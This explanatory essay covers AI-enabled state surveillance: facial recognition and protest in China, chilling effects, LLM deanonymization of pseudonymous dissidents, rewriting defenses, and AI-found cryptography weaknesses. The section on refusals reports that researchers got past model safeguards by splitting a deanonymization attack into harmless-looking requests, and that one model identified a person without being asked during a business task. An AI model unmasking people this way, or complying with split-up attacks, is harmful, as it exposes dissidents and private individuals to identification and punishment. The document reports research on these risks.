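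The Henan case fits the dilemma less well than the wrongful quarantines do. Officials apparently knew who the depositors were and used a health system to stop them, rather than guessing who might protest. The targeting was accurate, but it did harm because the public could see it was dishonest. It also didn't end the dispute, since a protest over the accounts went ahead that July and turned violent.

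That October, a banner attacking the "dictator" appeared on a bridge in Beijing. In November, people in several cities protested against the lockdowns, holding up blank sheets of paper. The government dropped most of its restrictions on December 7, then detained or pressured some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control until it provokes a backlash, then abruptly loosens control.

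Their other main case is Iran, where the government responded to the 2022 "Women, Life, Freedom" protests by installing AI street cameras to detect women who broke the law on covering their hair. Many women still left their hair uncovered. In January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces, the largest since the 1979 revolution. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

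Both cases show that a government with extensive surveillance can still face a mass uprising. Identifying people helps little when there are too many of them to punish, and in Iran the government fell back on soldiers and militiamen who were willing to shoot. The cases are weaker evidence that surveillance doesn't reduce protest, because the health codes and the hijab cameras weren't designed to predict revolts. Anastasopoulos and Lian also chose places where protest did break out, so their cases would not include any protest that surveillance prevented elsewhere.

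### Facial recognition and unrest in China

To measure how much protest surveillance prevents, researchers need to estimate how much unrest a place would have had without it. The best-known attempt, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), combined nearly three million Chinese government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 reports of local unrest from 2014 to 2020. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

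They first found that local police buy facial recognition because of unrest. When a prefecture (a unit of government below the province) had unusually high unrest in one quarter, its police bought more of the technology in the next. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

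This makes the effect on later protest hard to measure. If police buy the software where trouble is likely, those places may keep having more protests than others even if the software works. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which police can't control. On days when protests are breaking out around the country, local storms or clear skies help determine where people gather. The researchers used a statistical procedure to find the weather conditions that best predicted unrest on such days, then checked whether protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more facial recognition.

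An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much places differ) in past police purchases cut the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by about a quarter. The reduction was at least half when police had bought both facial recognition and cameras, but cameras alone had no such effect.

Three further checks support the result. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside the police did not significantly reduce unrest, so the explanation is probably not that modern, well-run cities have both more technology and fewer protests. If earlier crackdowns were responsible, the weather might have mattered less in places with a lot of recent unrest, but it did not. Accounting for police hiring also barely changed the estimate.

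But the estimate is imprecise. With the most controls, the standard error implies that the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 percent to a little over 50 percent. The purchases, unlike the weather, were also not close to random, and a police force that buys facial recognition may also change its tactics in ways that purchasing contracts don't record.

The measure of unrest has problems too. It comes from a database compiled automatically from news reports, and the Chinese state controls the country's media. Beraja and colleagues respond that censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, and that counts from Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, look very similar. Only about a quarter of the events were protests. The rest were demands and threats, such as a call for a leader to resign, but the results were similar for each kind.

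The study's evidence is strongest for local unrest that a change in the weather can encourage or discourage. It doesn't show whether facial recognition would stop people angry enough to march through a storm, or a national movement like the one of November 2022. Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's stability mainly to AI. They also don't count how many innocent people the police questioned or detained, so their result is compatible with the calibration dilemma, because a system could be wrong about most of the people it flags and still reduce protest.

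### Cameras, software and neighborhood agents

Newer work also finds that software matters more than cameras. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented at a conference in August 2026, used computer vision to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China, and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities that had bought facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. The number of cameras alone had no reliable effect on the number of protests in a city. Cameras did reduce protest in the most heavily watched spots, but only within about 200 meters, and some protests may have moved a street or two away.

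The study explains this by separating two effects. Visible cameras make people careful about where they stand, while facial recognition lets police identify them and visit an organizer before a protest grows. However, the citywide result is an association, and cities that buy facial recognition may also differ in ways the comparison doesn't account for.

Someone still has to visit residents in person, and China employs large numbers of neighborhood agents to do this, as well as to keep records and settle complaints. Guo found that both agents and cameras were associated with fewer protests, though the camera result conflicts with the other two studies. Only the agents made it less likely that a complaint would grow into unrest. They know the residents, and can promise help to some and warn others about the consequences of going further.

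Lian expects these agents to shirk, and Anastasopoulos and Lian expect them to distort the data. Many of the neighborhoods Guo studied score agents each month on a ten-point scale. An agent loses one point for missing a routine duty, such as a patrol record, but two to five for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action. The larger penalties give agents good reason to calm disputes, but also to avoid reporting them.

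Governments can also use surveillance to check that their own agents are doing their work. The sociologist Han Zhang studied 51,611 Chinese procurement contracts, including some for such systems. According to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), agents must carry phones that track their location and upload live photos to prove that they are on patrol. Cities that introduced this monitoring had a statistically significant fall in protests. Monitoring agents also costs less than watching the whole population, and the public minds it less.

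Zhang's finding weakens the argument that human staff will always limit what a surveillance state can do. Tracking agents' phones can expose the lazy ones who skip their visits, but it is less useful against dishonesty, because a phone can't show whether an agent reported a conversation truthfully. Agents who patrol reliably in a quiet year might still refuse to beat their neighbors in a crisis.

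### Facial recognition at protests

Police can use facial recognition during a protest or afterwards. During a protest, software compares faces caught on camera with a watchlist. As in any search for rare targets, false matches can outnumber correct ones because so few people in the crowd are on the list. Suppose 100,000 people march, 50 of them are on the list, and the software finds 45 of them but wrongly matches one marcher in a thousand. Police would get 45 correct alerts and about 100 false ones.

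After a protest, police can use a photograph of the crowd to look up everyone in it. If the government treats attendance itself as an offense, nearly everyone in the photograph is a target, and the base-rate problem mostly disappears. The software can still misidentify someone, but the police no longer have to predict anything. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much better at confirming who someone is than at picking out future opponents from millions of people. In Moscow, the subway's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin after he held a one-man demonstration in 2019. He took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2023 that using facial recognition this way without strict safeguards violated his right to privacy.

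Many governments, including elected ones, now have the technology. Amnesty International (2026) has documented abuses linked to it in the Occupied Palestinian Territories, Argentina, New York City and the Indian city of Hyderabad. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) has a chapter on facial recognition, with case studies from Brazil, Britain, and Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territories. The organization concludes that both democratic and authoritarian governments use surveillance technology in ways that erode human rights, and that some tools are too intrusive to use at all.

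During India's mass youth protests in 2026, which began over leaked exam papers, police sent vans with 360-degree cameras to scan the crowds and flag anyone in their databases. The Human Rights Foundation (*HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 12*) reports that activists have asked the Delhi High Court and the Supreme Court to declare this surveillance unconstitutional and order the police to destroy the data. The civil-society alliance CIVICUS reports that critics see a network of 6,000 facial recognition cameras in Egypt as an attempt to prevent a repeat of the 2011 protests that toppled Hosni Mubarak.

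Such tools can be cheap by government standards. Amnesty International found that Argentina spent at least $1.2 million in 2024 and 2025 on facial recognition, social media monitoring and aerial surveillance. Amnesty says these tools deter protest there, a claim based partly on interviews with 21 people. Interviews can show that some people stayed home out of fear, but not how many did.

Privacy International's *Protest surveillance into court* also found prosecutors using police footage against protesters in Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas. Defendants can struggle to challenge this footage because the police often gather it in secret, and the authorities may present it misleadingly or delete the parts that would help the defense. A false match used as evidence can therefore do more harm than one that only leads to an unnecessary police visit.

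### Chilling effects

Surveillance can also reduce protest without identifying anyone. It can have a chilling effect, in which people avoid doing something lawful because they fear it could be used against them. During protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, a police officer in a helicopter told the crowd over a loudspeaker, "I have all of you on camera. I'm going to come to your house." Biometric Update's *Police, federal video surveillance of anti-ICE protests in Los Angeles raise alarms* reports that many people took this as a real threat because the department had long used facial recognition. The warning could deter anyone who heard it, even if the police never ran a facial recognition search.

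In July 2026 the legal scholar Jon Penney and the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that AI will make such chilling effects much stronger. Their essay, Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, lists four things that chill behavior and add to one another: surveillance itself, personalization, uncertainty and authority. Lao Duan, whom China had blacklisted over unpaid loans, experienced several of these at once on a visit to Beijing. A camera system recognized him at an intersection, and a large electronic billboard displayed his face, name and ID number with a message calling him untrustworthy.

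Penney and Schneier are most worried about slow changes in what a society accepts. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were once illegal and widely considered immoral. Over decades many people stopped thinking them immoral, and the law changed only later. That could happen because some people broke the law, mostly without punishment, and others saw that no great harm followed. If cameras and software catch every violation, fewer people will break the law, and others will have less chance to see whether harm follows. The argument is plausible, but Penney and Schneier go too far when they call social progress under such surveillance "impossible". People also change laws by arguing openly against them, and Iranian women went on breaking the hijab law in front of cameras.

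Penney measured a chilling effect on a smaller scale, in a study recounted in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to Penney's book. Views of 48 Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects fell significantly after Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's surveillance programs in 2013. This before-and-after comparison captures real behavior, but it can't fully rule out other reasons for the fall.

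The best recent evidence from an autocracy is an experiment in Kazakhstan. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people and reminded a random group that the government could access information about what they did online. People in this group were 3.3 percentage points more likely to avoid answering sensitive questions. Promising another group that encryption would keep their answers confidential made no detectable difference, perhaps because they didn't believe the promise.

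The effect averaged 3.3 points, but it was 6.1 points among people who follow foreign media and 0.9 among everyone else. Those who follow foreign media are generally more willing to express political opinions, so they may be the people a protest needs in order to start. In Granovetter's model, silencing a few early joiners can matter more than silencing many who would have joined late. But declining to answer a survey question is very different from staying home on the day of a march.

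For *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 people in Switzerland 19 sets of reading over six weeks. Some articles mentioned how companies and governments collect data, and others covered the same subject without mentioning data collection. After reading about data collection, people were less comfortable sharing an opinion online, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. They were also less willing to search for sensitive information or disclose it. But people who happened to receive more of these articles were not consistently more inhibited than people who received fewer.

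The experiment probably measured only part of the effect. Participants already felt quite closely watched, at about 3.7 out of 5, and the articles raised this by less than a tenth of a point. To measure the rest, researchers would have to make people feel unwatched, which is much harder than reminding them of surveillance. Festic and colleagues cite two other studies that found no effect. In one, teaching 500 Austrian students about data collection did not change their behavior. The other found no direct chilling of political expression on Facebook after Hong Kong's national security law.

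Chilling effects can also wear off. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) argues that surveillance in China makes people more compliant in everyday life, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and reassess the risk of disobeying. Anastasopoulos and Lian think chilling effects could also end suddenly. They call a government's exaggeration of what its AI can detect the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. The bluff makes people hide their discontent from the government and from one another. If the system then fails in public, everyone learns at once that everyone else has seen it fail.

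Most of this research concerns ordinary internet users. Storbeck, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) point out in *Surveillance experiences of extinction rebellion activists and police* that little of it looks at activists. An organizer who already assumes the police are watching may not be frightened by another camera, and is more likely to look for a way to avoid being recognized.

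## Can a dissident still stay anonymous online?

Suppose a nurse in an authoritarian country writes about her hospital under a false name on a foreign website. Over two years she mentions her night shifts, the bridge she crosses to work, her daughter starting school, and her liking for old Italian films. No single detail identifies her, but together they may fit only one person in the city.

Pseudonymous writers have always left clues like these. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem back to the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, birth date and gender single out 87 percent of Americans. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used a handful of movies per person to match supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film website IMDb.

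Their method needed data already sorted into tables, such as titles, ratings and dates. To unmask the nurse, someone would have had to read hundreds of posts, note the useful details, find people who might fit and rule them out one at a time. Most pseudonyms worked because this could take a skilled investigator hours, which made sense only for important targets.

AI removes much of the work of identifying people in anonymous data. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Netflix experiment with general-purpose models that had only plain-language instructions. Given two slightly inaccurate ratings from one person, GPT-5 picked the right record out of 1,000 in 79 percent of cases, compared with 56 to 60 percent for the older, purpose-built method. Claude 4.5 was right in only 53 percent, so the result depends on the model, but neither model needed a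 specialist to design the attack.

A government that can force a website to hand over a user's phone number or internet address doesn't need to study the user's posts to identify them. Studying posts matters most when the site is abroad, refuses to cooperate or never collected the information.

### How AI links an account to a person

Lermen and colleagues divide the work into four steps: extract, search, reason and calibrate. First, a language model summarizes the details in a person's posts that might help identify them, such as a city, a job, a hobby or a strong opinion. Software then converts this summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar summaries. Using embeddings, the software can quickly compare one account with tens of thousands of profiles and produce a shortlist.

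In the third step, a model reasons about the people on the shortlist and picks the best match, or none. For the nurse, it might rule out a colleague who works days and another who has only sons. In the last step, calibration, the system estimates how likely each match is to be right, and the user sets a cutoff. A higher cutoff produces fewer wrong names but misses more correct ones.

The reasoning step helps most when mistakes have to be rare. In one test where 99 percent of matches had to be correct, search alone found 4.4 percent of the targets, and adding reasoning raised this to 45.1 percent. With less time to reason, the model found 36.0 percent. This suggests the method will improve as models get better at reasoning, even without a redesign.

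### What the experiments found

In their simplest test, Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent with web access descriptions of 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and asked it to identify each one. All the users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew the right answers. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers before the test. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67 percent. It named the wrong person 25 times, so 90 percent of its guesses were correct, and it made no guess in nearly all the other cases.

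Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. A ministry could therefore try 10,000 accounts for $10,000 to $40,000. An investigator who needed four hours per account would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 working years, to do the same job.

In a second test, the researchers worked in the opposite direction, starting with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With 99 percent of their matches correct, they found 45.1 percent of the owners, compared with 0.1 percent for a version of the 2008 Netflix method. A ministry could use this approach if it already suspected the nurse and wanted to know what she was writing.

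A government could also use AI to compile a file on a dissident. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent that assembles a detailed profile from public sources, usually starting with just a full name and an affiliation. Each profile took less than ten minutes and $3 to produce, and more than 90 percent of the facts were accurate.

The 45.1 percent figure is less stable than it looks. Lermen and colleagues reported 33.0 percent for the same number of accounts and the same precision when they tested how the size of the search affects the result. At 99 percent precision, about 445 correct matches allow only four or five wrong ones, so a couple of extra mistakes can change the result a lot. Either figure is still hundreds of times higher than the older method's.

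Starting again under a new name may not help much. The researchers split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, with a year's gap between them, and treated the parts as separate accounts. Their system then searched 10,000 candidates for each person's later account. It found 67 percent of them at 90 percent precision and 38 percent at 99 percent precision. The topics had changed over the year, but people kept the same professions, hobbies and home towns and still mentioned them.

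The more someone posts, the easier they are to find. Another Reddit test used only what people had written about movies in different discussion groups. At 90 percent precision, the system matched 3.1 percent of people whose posts in both places had just one movie in common, but 48.1 percent of those with ten or more in common. An account that posts one announcement and disappears gives the ministry far less evidence than the nurse's two years of stories.

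### People who expected to be anonymous

These subjects had all either made their identities easy to check or been matched only with themselves. Interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025 allowed a better test of real anonymity. An AI tool had interviewed 1,250 professionals about their work, and the company had removed names and other details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific scientific works, which in some cases identified the interviewee. Lermen and colleagues then ran their agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews and judged that it had correctly identified nine people. It also named two people whose careers didn't match what the interviewees had said.

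Nobody could confirm those matches with the scientists, and scientists are unusually easy to find because their publications describe the same projects. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) examined all 1,250 interviews, including those with creative workers and other professionals, and verified only 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. That rate is probably a better guide to the risk for someone who gives a single interview and has little public record of their work, though it is still high enough to matter if the penalty is prison.

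To measure success more reliably, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on the public web pages of real people. The best of their 15 model set-ups identified 47 to 48 percent of these people. They were again easy targets, because they had volunteered to answer strangers' questions on Reddit and had linked to pages about themselves. But two of the best models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were open-weight, so a ministry could run an attack of this quality without an account at any AI company.

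The models' confidence ratings also helped separate correct guesses from wrong ones. When Wen and Li kept only the names that a model had marked as high confidence, the share that were correct rose from 18–45 percent to 89–97 percent in six of the set-ups. A ministry with too few officers to check every name could start with the high-confidence names.

### How far the results apply to dissidents

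A careful dissident would be harder to find than most of these subjects. The researchers removed direct identifiers from the Hacker News profiles but left in universities, cities and interests. People who link to their own LinkedIn pages have little reason to hide these details. In a smaller test on Reddit users discussing software careers, the agent identified only 9 of 36, probably because many wrote about their work in general terms. Lermen and colleagues warn that their tests may overstate recall for these reasons.

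They expect precision to hold up better, since a well-calibrated system should decline to guess when it has little evidence. This is less certain, because every person in the LinkedIn test had a Hacker News account to find. In a real search, some people would have none, and any account the system assigned to them would be wrong.

A national search would also involve many more candidates. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90 percent precision fell from 90 percent with 10 accounts to 68 percent with 1,000 and 55 percent with 89,000, an average of about nine percentage points for every tenfold increase. If that trend continued, recall would be about 45 percent with a million accounts. The estimate from the split Reddit histories, which were tested in groups of no more than 10,000, was lower, at 35 percent. Both figures are extrapolations, and a whole country might contain many more near-identical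 people than the trend allows for, such as other night-shift nurses with young daughters.

But a ministry has information that the researchers didn't. The nurse may have no LinkedIn page, but the health service has a list of its staff, with their addresses and shifts. In Wen and Li's experiment, models named the right person in over 88 percent of cases once that person appeared in a search result, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the right page. A staff list would remove most of that difficulty and cut the number of candidates from millions to a few thousand. No published experiment has tested this. Nearly all the research also used English, and the models may do worse in some other languages.

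### Searches in which almost nobody has a match

Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match in the database, their system would still find at least 9 percent of those matches, and 90 percent of the matches it reported would be correct. If they are right, this would greatly strengthen the case that mass deanonymization is feasible. A ministry might face similar odds if it compared every anonymous account on a large website with its files on a few hundred known activists.

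Their formula for precision extends the one for rare targets in the previous section. Let π be the share of accounts that have a match in the database, and R the recall. Let W be the share of those accounts for which the system names the wrong person, and F the share of accounts without a match for which it names anyone at all. Then

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F).

Suppose the ministry searches a million accounts, of which 100 have a match. With 9 percent recall, the system correctly identifies nine people. To reach 90 percent precision, it can make only one false match in the whole search. Because 999,900 of the accounts have no match, F, the rate of false matches among them, has to be about one in a million or lower.

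The researchers estimated F from about 5,000 accounts without a match. A single false alarm would have made F one in 5,000 and the estimated precision about 4 percent. They reported 90 percent, so the test must have produced no false alarms at that cutoff. When F is zero, the last term of the formula disappears and π cancels out, so the estimated precision stays the same however rare matches become.

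But even with no false alarms in 5,000 tries, the true rate could be as high as about three in 5,000, according to a standard statistical rule for 95 percent confidence. The table shows what each rate would mean for the ministry's search, assuming that W is zero.

| False-alarm rate | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 9 | 200 | 4% |
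| 3 in 5,000 | 9 | 600 | 1.5% |

The researchers would need to test about three million accounts that have no match, and get no false alarms, to show that the false-alarm rate is as low as one in a million. Their 9 percent estimate could be right, but the experiment is hundreds of times too small to establish it.

This weakens the evidence that AI can unmask a whole website at once more than the evidence that it can find the nurse. If the ministry knows that her account belongs to someone on the hospital staff list, a match exists and π is 1. The ministry then has to pick her out from a few thousand people, which the experiments suggest AI does fairly well.

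### Rewriting as a defense

The nurse can use AI too, by having a model rewrite her posts before she publishes them. This can disguise how she writes, including her favorite words, sentence length and punctuation. It can also make the details she reveals less specific, but that is harder to do without spoiling the post.

Rewriting a text with AI can hide its author's style fairly well. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built a system that compares an unsigned news article with a suspect's earlier work. Given 500 earlier articles, it scored 0.827 on a scale that combines precision and recall, where guessing would score about 0.5. A simple AI paraphrase lowered the score only to 0.762, because it often kept the original sentence structure. When the paraphrasing model also received a list of the writing habits that had identified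 the author, the score fell to 0.561, close to guessing.

The attack was much weaker without a suspect. Even with a large database of authors, its top three guesses included the right one only 16 percent of the time, and guided rewriting cut this to about 1 percent. Writing style therefore seems more useful for checking whether a suspect wrote a text than for identifying an unknown writer.

Protecting a single article is easier than protecting an account, because the small writing habits that remain in each post add up. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, cite an earlier Reddit experiment in which the attacker's eight best guesses included the author 2 percent of the time when the attacker had one comment, and 93 percent of the time with sixteen. Their tool therefore generates several versions of each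 post and chooses a combination that looks less like one person's work and more like that of other users.

Ma and colleagues tested their tool on 250 bloggers by checking whether an attacker could match two sets of 16 rewritten posts by the same person. The correct blogger was among the attacker's top eight guesses 61 percent of the time, compared with 84 and 94 percent for two older tools that rewrite each post separately. Random guessing would succeed about 3 percent of the time. The new tool is an improvement, but the police could still visit all eight people on the attacker's list. The tool may also make one person's writing so similar to a stranger's that the stranger gets the blame.

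Rewriting also changed some of the meaning. In the Reddit test, about one post in six changed sentiment, for example from neutral to negative. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that topics, events and preferences can survive rewriting. This is a serious weakness against a system like Lermen and colleagues', which relies mainly on what people say. If the nurse writes that her ward turned away three wounded protesters on Tuesday night, the police can look up who was on duty, even if rewriting has disguised her style.

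Hiding that kind of information means removing it or making it vaguer. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) present AURA, a tool that searches the web to find which details could identify a speaker, replaces them with more general ones, and checks how much the new version still reveals. They tested it on 53 of the Anthropic interviews in which earlier attacks had identified the speaker or narrowed the search to a few people. After standard software had removed names and similar identifiers, three AI attackers still identified between 26 and 40 of the speakers. An earlier AI anonymizer reduced this to between 10 and 12, and AURA's strongest versions reduced it to between 0 and 7.

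This is the best result for the defense, and versions built on open-weight models did about as well, so the nurse wouldn't have to send her drafts to an AI company. However, those versions kept only 72 to 76 percent of the information the researchers wanted to preserve. A social scientist might accept that loss, but the nurse could lose the ward, the date and the number of wounded, which readers would need to check her accusation. AURA also protects one document at a time, and nobody has shown that it would protect two years of posts by the same person.

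She could mislead the ministry by inventing details instead. Wen and Li found that replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, although several models treated the contradictions as errors in the transcript. But readers who catch her in a lie about her job may stop believing what she writes about the hospital.

Hiding a pseudonymous writer's style from the police can also hide it from followers, who may recognize and trust that voice. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that AI could usually keep the content of students' forum posts but struggled to make them still sound like students. On one of their three datasets, the methods that hid authorship best also lost more of the original style.

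The same problem affects people who use chatbots through a proxy, a service that passes on their questions without revealing who they are. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether anonymous conversations could be linked to people whose earlier chats an AI company already held. Its system linked at least one conversation for 50 to 75 percent of a group of about 30 programmers, and for up to 10 percent of general users. Rewriting made little difference, partly because a single unprotected conversation was enough to make the link. The result for general users is weak because the system also wrongly linked up to 10 percent of people who had no earlier chats on record. Such a link would be a reason to investigate someone, but poor proof that they wrote the conversation.

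### Refusals by AI companies

AI companies could make deanonymization harder by training their models to refuse it, but current models refuse inconsistently. Zhang and Zhang found that models usually refused explicit requests to deanonymize an author but often agreed to compare an article's style with that of known authors. Li, Wen and Li recorded no refusals when they asked three commercial models to identify people from interviews.

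Splitting up the task makes refusals even less effective, as it did for the developers of surveillance software described earlier, because a model that sees only one step has little reason to refuse it. Li got around safeguards by breaking the attack into harmless-looking requests. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can block their method, because each step resembles ordinary work, such as summarizing someone's career for a recruiter, finding similar customers for a shop, or checking for a bank whether two records belong to the same person.

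A model sometimes identifies people without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one with identifying information and one without, and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Only one person appeared in both tables. In one set of 20 tests, Claude 4.5 identified that person 16 times. GPT-5 did this far less often, but when the user named a target, it found that person's anonymous record in up to 19 of 20 cases.

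Telling the models to protect privacy nearly eliminated this, but it also cut Claude's success at the assigned task from 99 to 45 percent when the user had named a target. GPT-5 lost only about five points. Wen and Li found that a privacy instruction reduced correct identifications from 75 to 22 percent. But in 37 percent of the cases where the model withheld a name, its web searches had already found it, so anyone who could read the search results would still have the name.

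A ministry running an open-weight model can also delete the privacy instruction. Websites may be able to do more than AI companies, because the attacker needs the posts whatever model it uses. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how quickly anyone can download users' data, detecting automated collection and restricting bulk exports. These measures would slow a search of a whole website but do little for the nurse if an officer is already reading her account. They also wouldn't affect existing copies, such as the public archives of Reddit comments the researchers used.

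### Who gains

AI helps the state more than it helps an anonymous dissident, because she has to be careful in every post and a single mistake can be enough to identify her. If she reveals an identifying detail in one post out of 200, and these slips are independent, the chance that she has made at least one after 500 posts is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92 percent. A rewriting tool that catches nine slips in ten would lower this to about 22 percent, which is a large improvement but still a serious risk.

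The ministry can also save her posts and search them again whenever a better model or a new database becomes available, and she can't change the copies it holds. Before she publishes, she can run the same kind of attack on her own writing for a few dollars and remove whatever gave her away. But if the attack fails, she learns only that a current model couldn't find her using public information, not whether next year's model could do so with the hospital's staff list.

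Some kinds of anonymity remain fairly strong. Someone who posts a meeting place once, in plain language and from a new account, reveals almost nothing for a model to match. Writers who keep one name for years and describe what they have seen face the greatest danger. Readers have the most reason to trust these writers because they can compare each new report with earlier ones, but a government can make the same comparison to try to identify the writer.

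## Does encryption still protect private messages?

A government that has identified its opponents may still not know what they tell one another. If they use an app with end-to-end encryption, the government can try to break the mathematics that scrambles their messages, change the law to make the app's maker help, or use spyware to copy the messages from a phone. Breaking the mathematics long seemed the least promising option. In the autumn of 2026, AI made it look more realistic, at least for a few rich states, but most governments would still find it easier to change the law.

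Without end-to-end encryption, police may be able to get private messages just by asking the company that stores them. *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (Whittaker, 2024) describes the case of Jessica Burgess, a Nebraska mother who went to prison for two years after helping her daughter end a pregnancy. Key evidence came from unencrypted Facebook messages that Meta gave to the police. If the messages had been end-to-end encrypted, Meta could not have given police a readable copy. Whittaker is the president of Signal, an app that encrypts every conversation this way.

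### How two phones agree on a key

To encrypt a conversation, two phones need to share a key, a number that nobody else knows. They have to agree on it over a network that the police may be tapping. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to do this in 1976. Many messaging apps use a version based on an elliptic curve, an equation whose solutions, called points, can be added to give other points.

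Both phones start with the same point, G. One picks a secret number a and sends the point aG, the result of adding G to itself a times. The other picks b and sends bG. Each phone multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number, so both arrive at abG and make the key from it. The police can see aG and bG, but they need a or b to get the key, and working out a from aG is extremely hard.

The best published method for breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve, a common size, takes about 2^128 steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about ten trillion years. If someone found a method that took 2^100 steps, the machine would still need about 40,000 years. Cryptographers would call the curve broken, but no police force could read the messages it protects. At 2^80 steps the machine would need two weeks, and a rich intelligence agency could start reading the messages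 of selected targets.

RSA, an older system, relies on the difficulty of factoring, which means finding the two large prime numbers that someone multiplied together to make a key. For a number N, the work that the best published method needs grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

In 2020 researchers factored an 829-bit number. By this formula, a 1,024-bit key would take about 200 times as much computing to factor, and a 2,048-bit key, a common size today, about 230 billion times as much. Neglected systems with short keys are therefore the most exposed. Even without new mathematics, AI could make attacks on them easier by doing some of the skilled work of adapting and running the factoring software.

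A large enough quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody has built one, but cryptographers have designed post-quantum cryptography to resist such machines. The US standards agency, NIST, has approved ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message.

### What AI found in the autumn of 2026

On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both depend on hard lattice problems. An internal Claude model had found a new quantum-computer attack on lattices that repeat a pattern to save space. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. Even against their smallest versions, it would need far more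 than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need vastly fewer operations, and even those are far beyond what anyone can carry out.

For a fixed number of repeating blocks, each of size n, the attack takes about n^O(log n) steps. That number grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected, so a designer who relied on bigger blocks for security would get less than planned. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add more blocks instead, so the speedup doesn't carry over to them directly.

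CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, and does not know whether improvements will make the standards easier to break in practice. It still recommends switching to them, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the systems they replace. Ryan (2026) agrees in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. Some findings also help defenders. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on the main lattice systems, and other results in the papers strengthen the case for lattices without a repeating pattern.

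The more serious announcement came on December 2, when the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told the operators of classified government systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned different algorithms from the lattice papers.

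On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a software error can't fix them. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards do not have these weaknesses. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and will not publish their methods.

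### Which systems are affected

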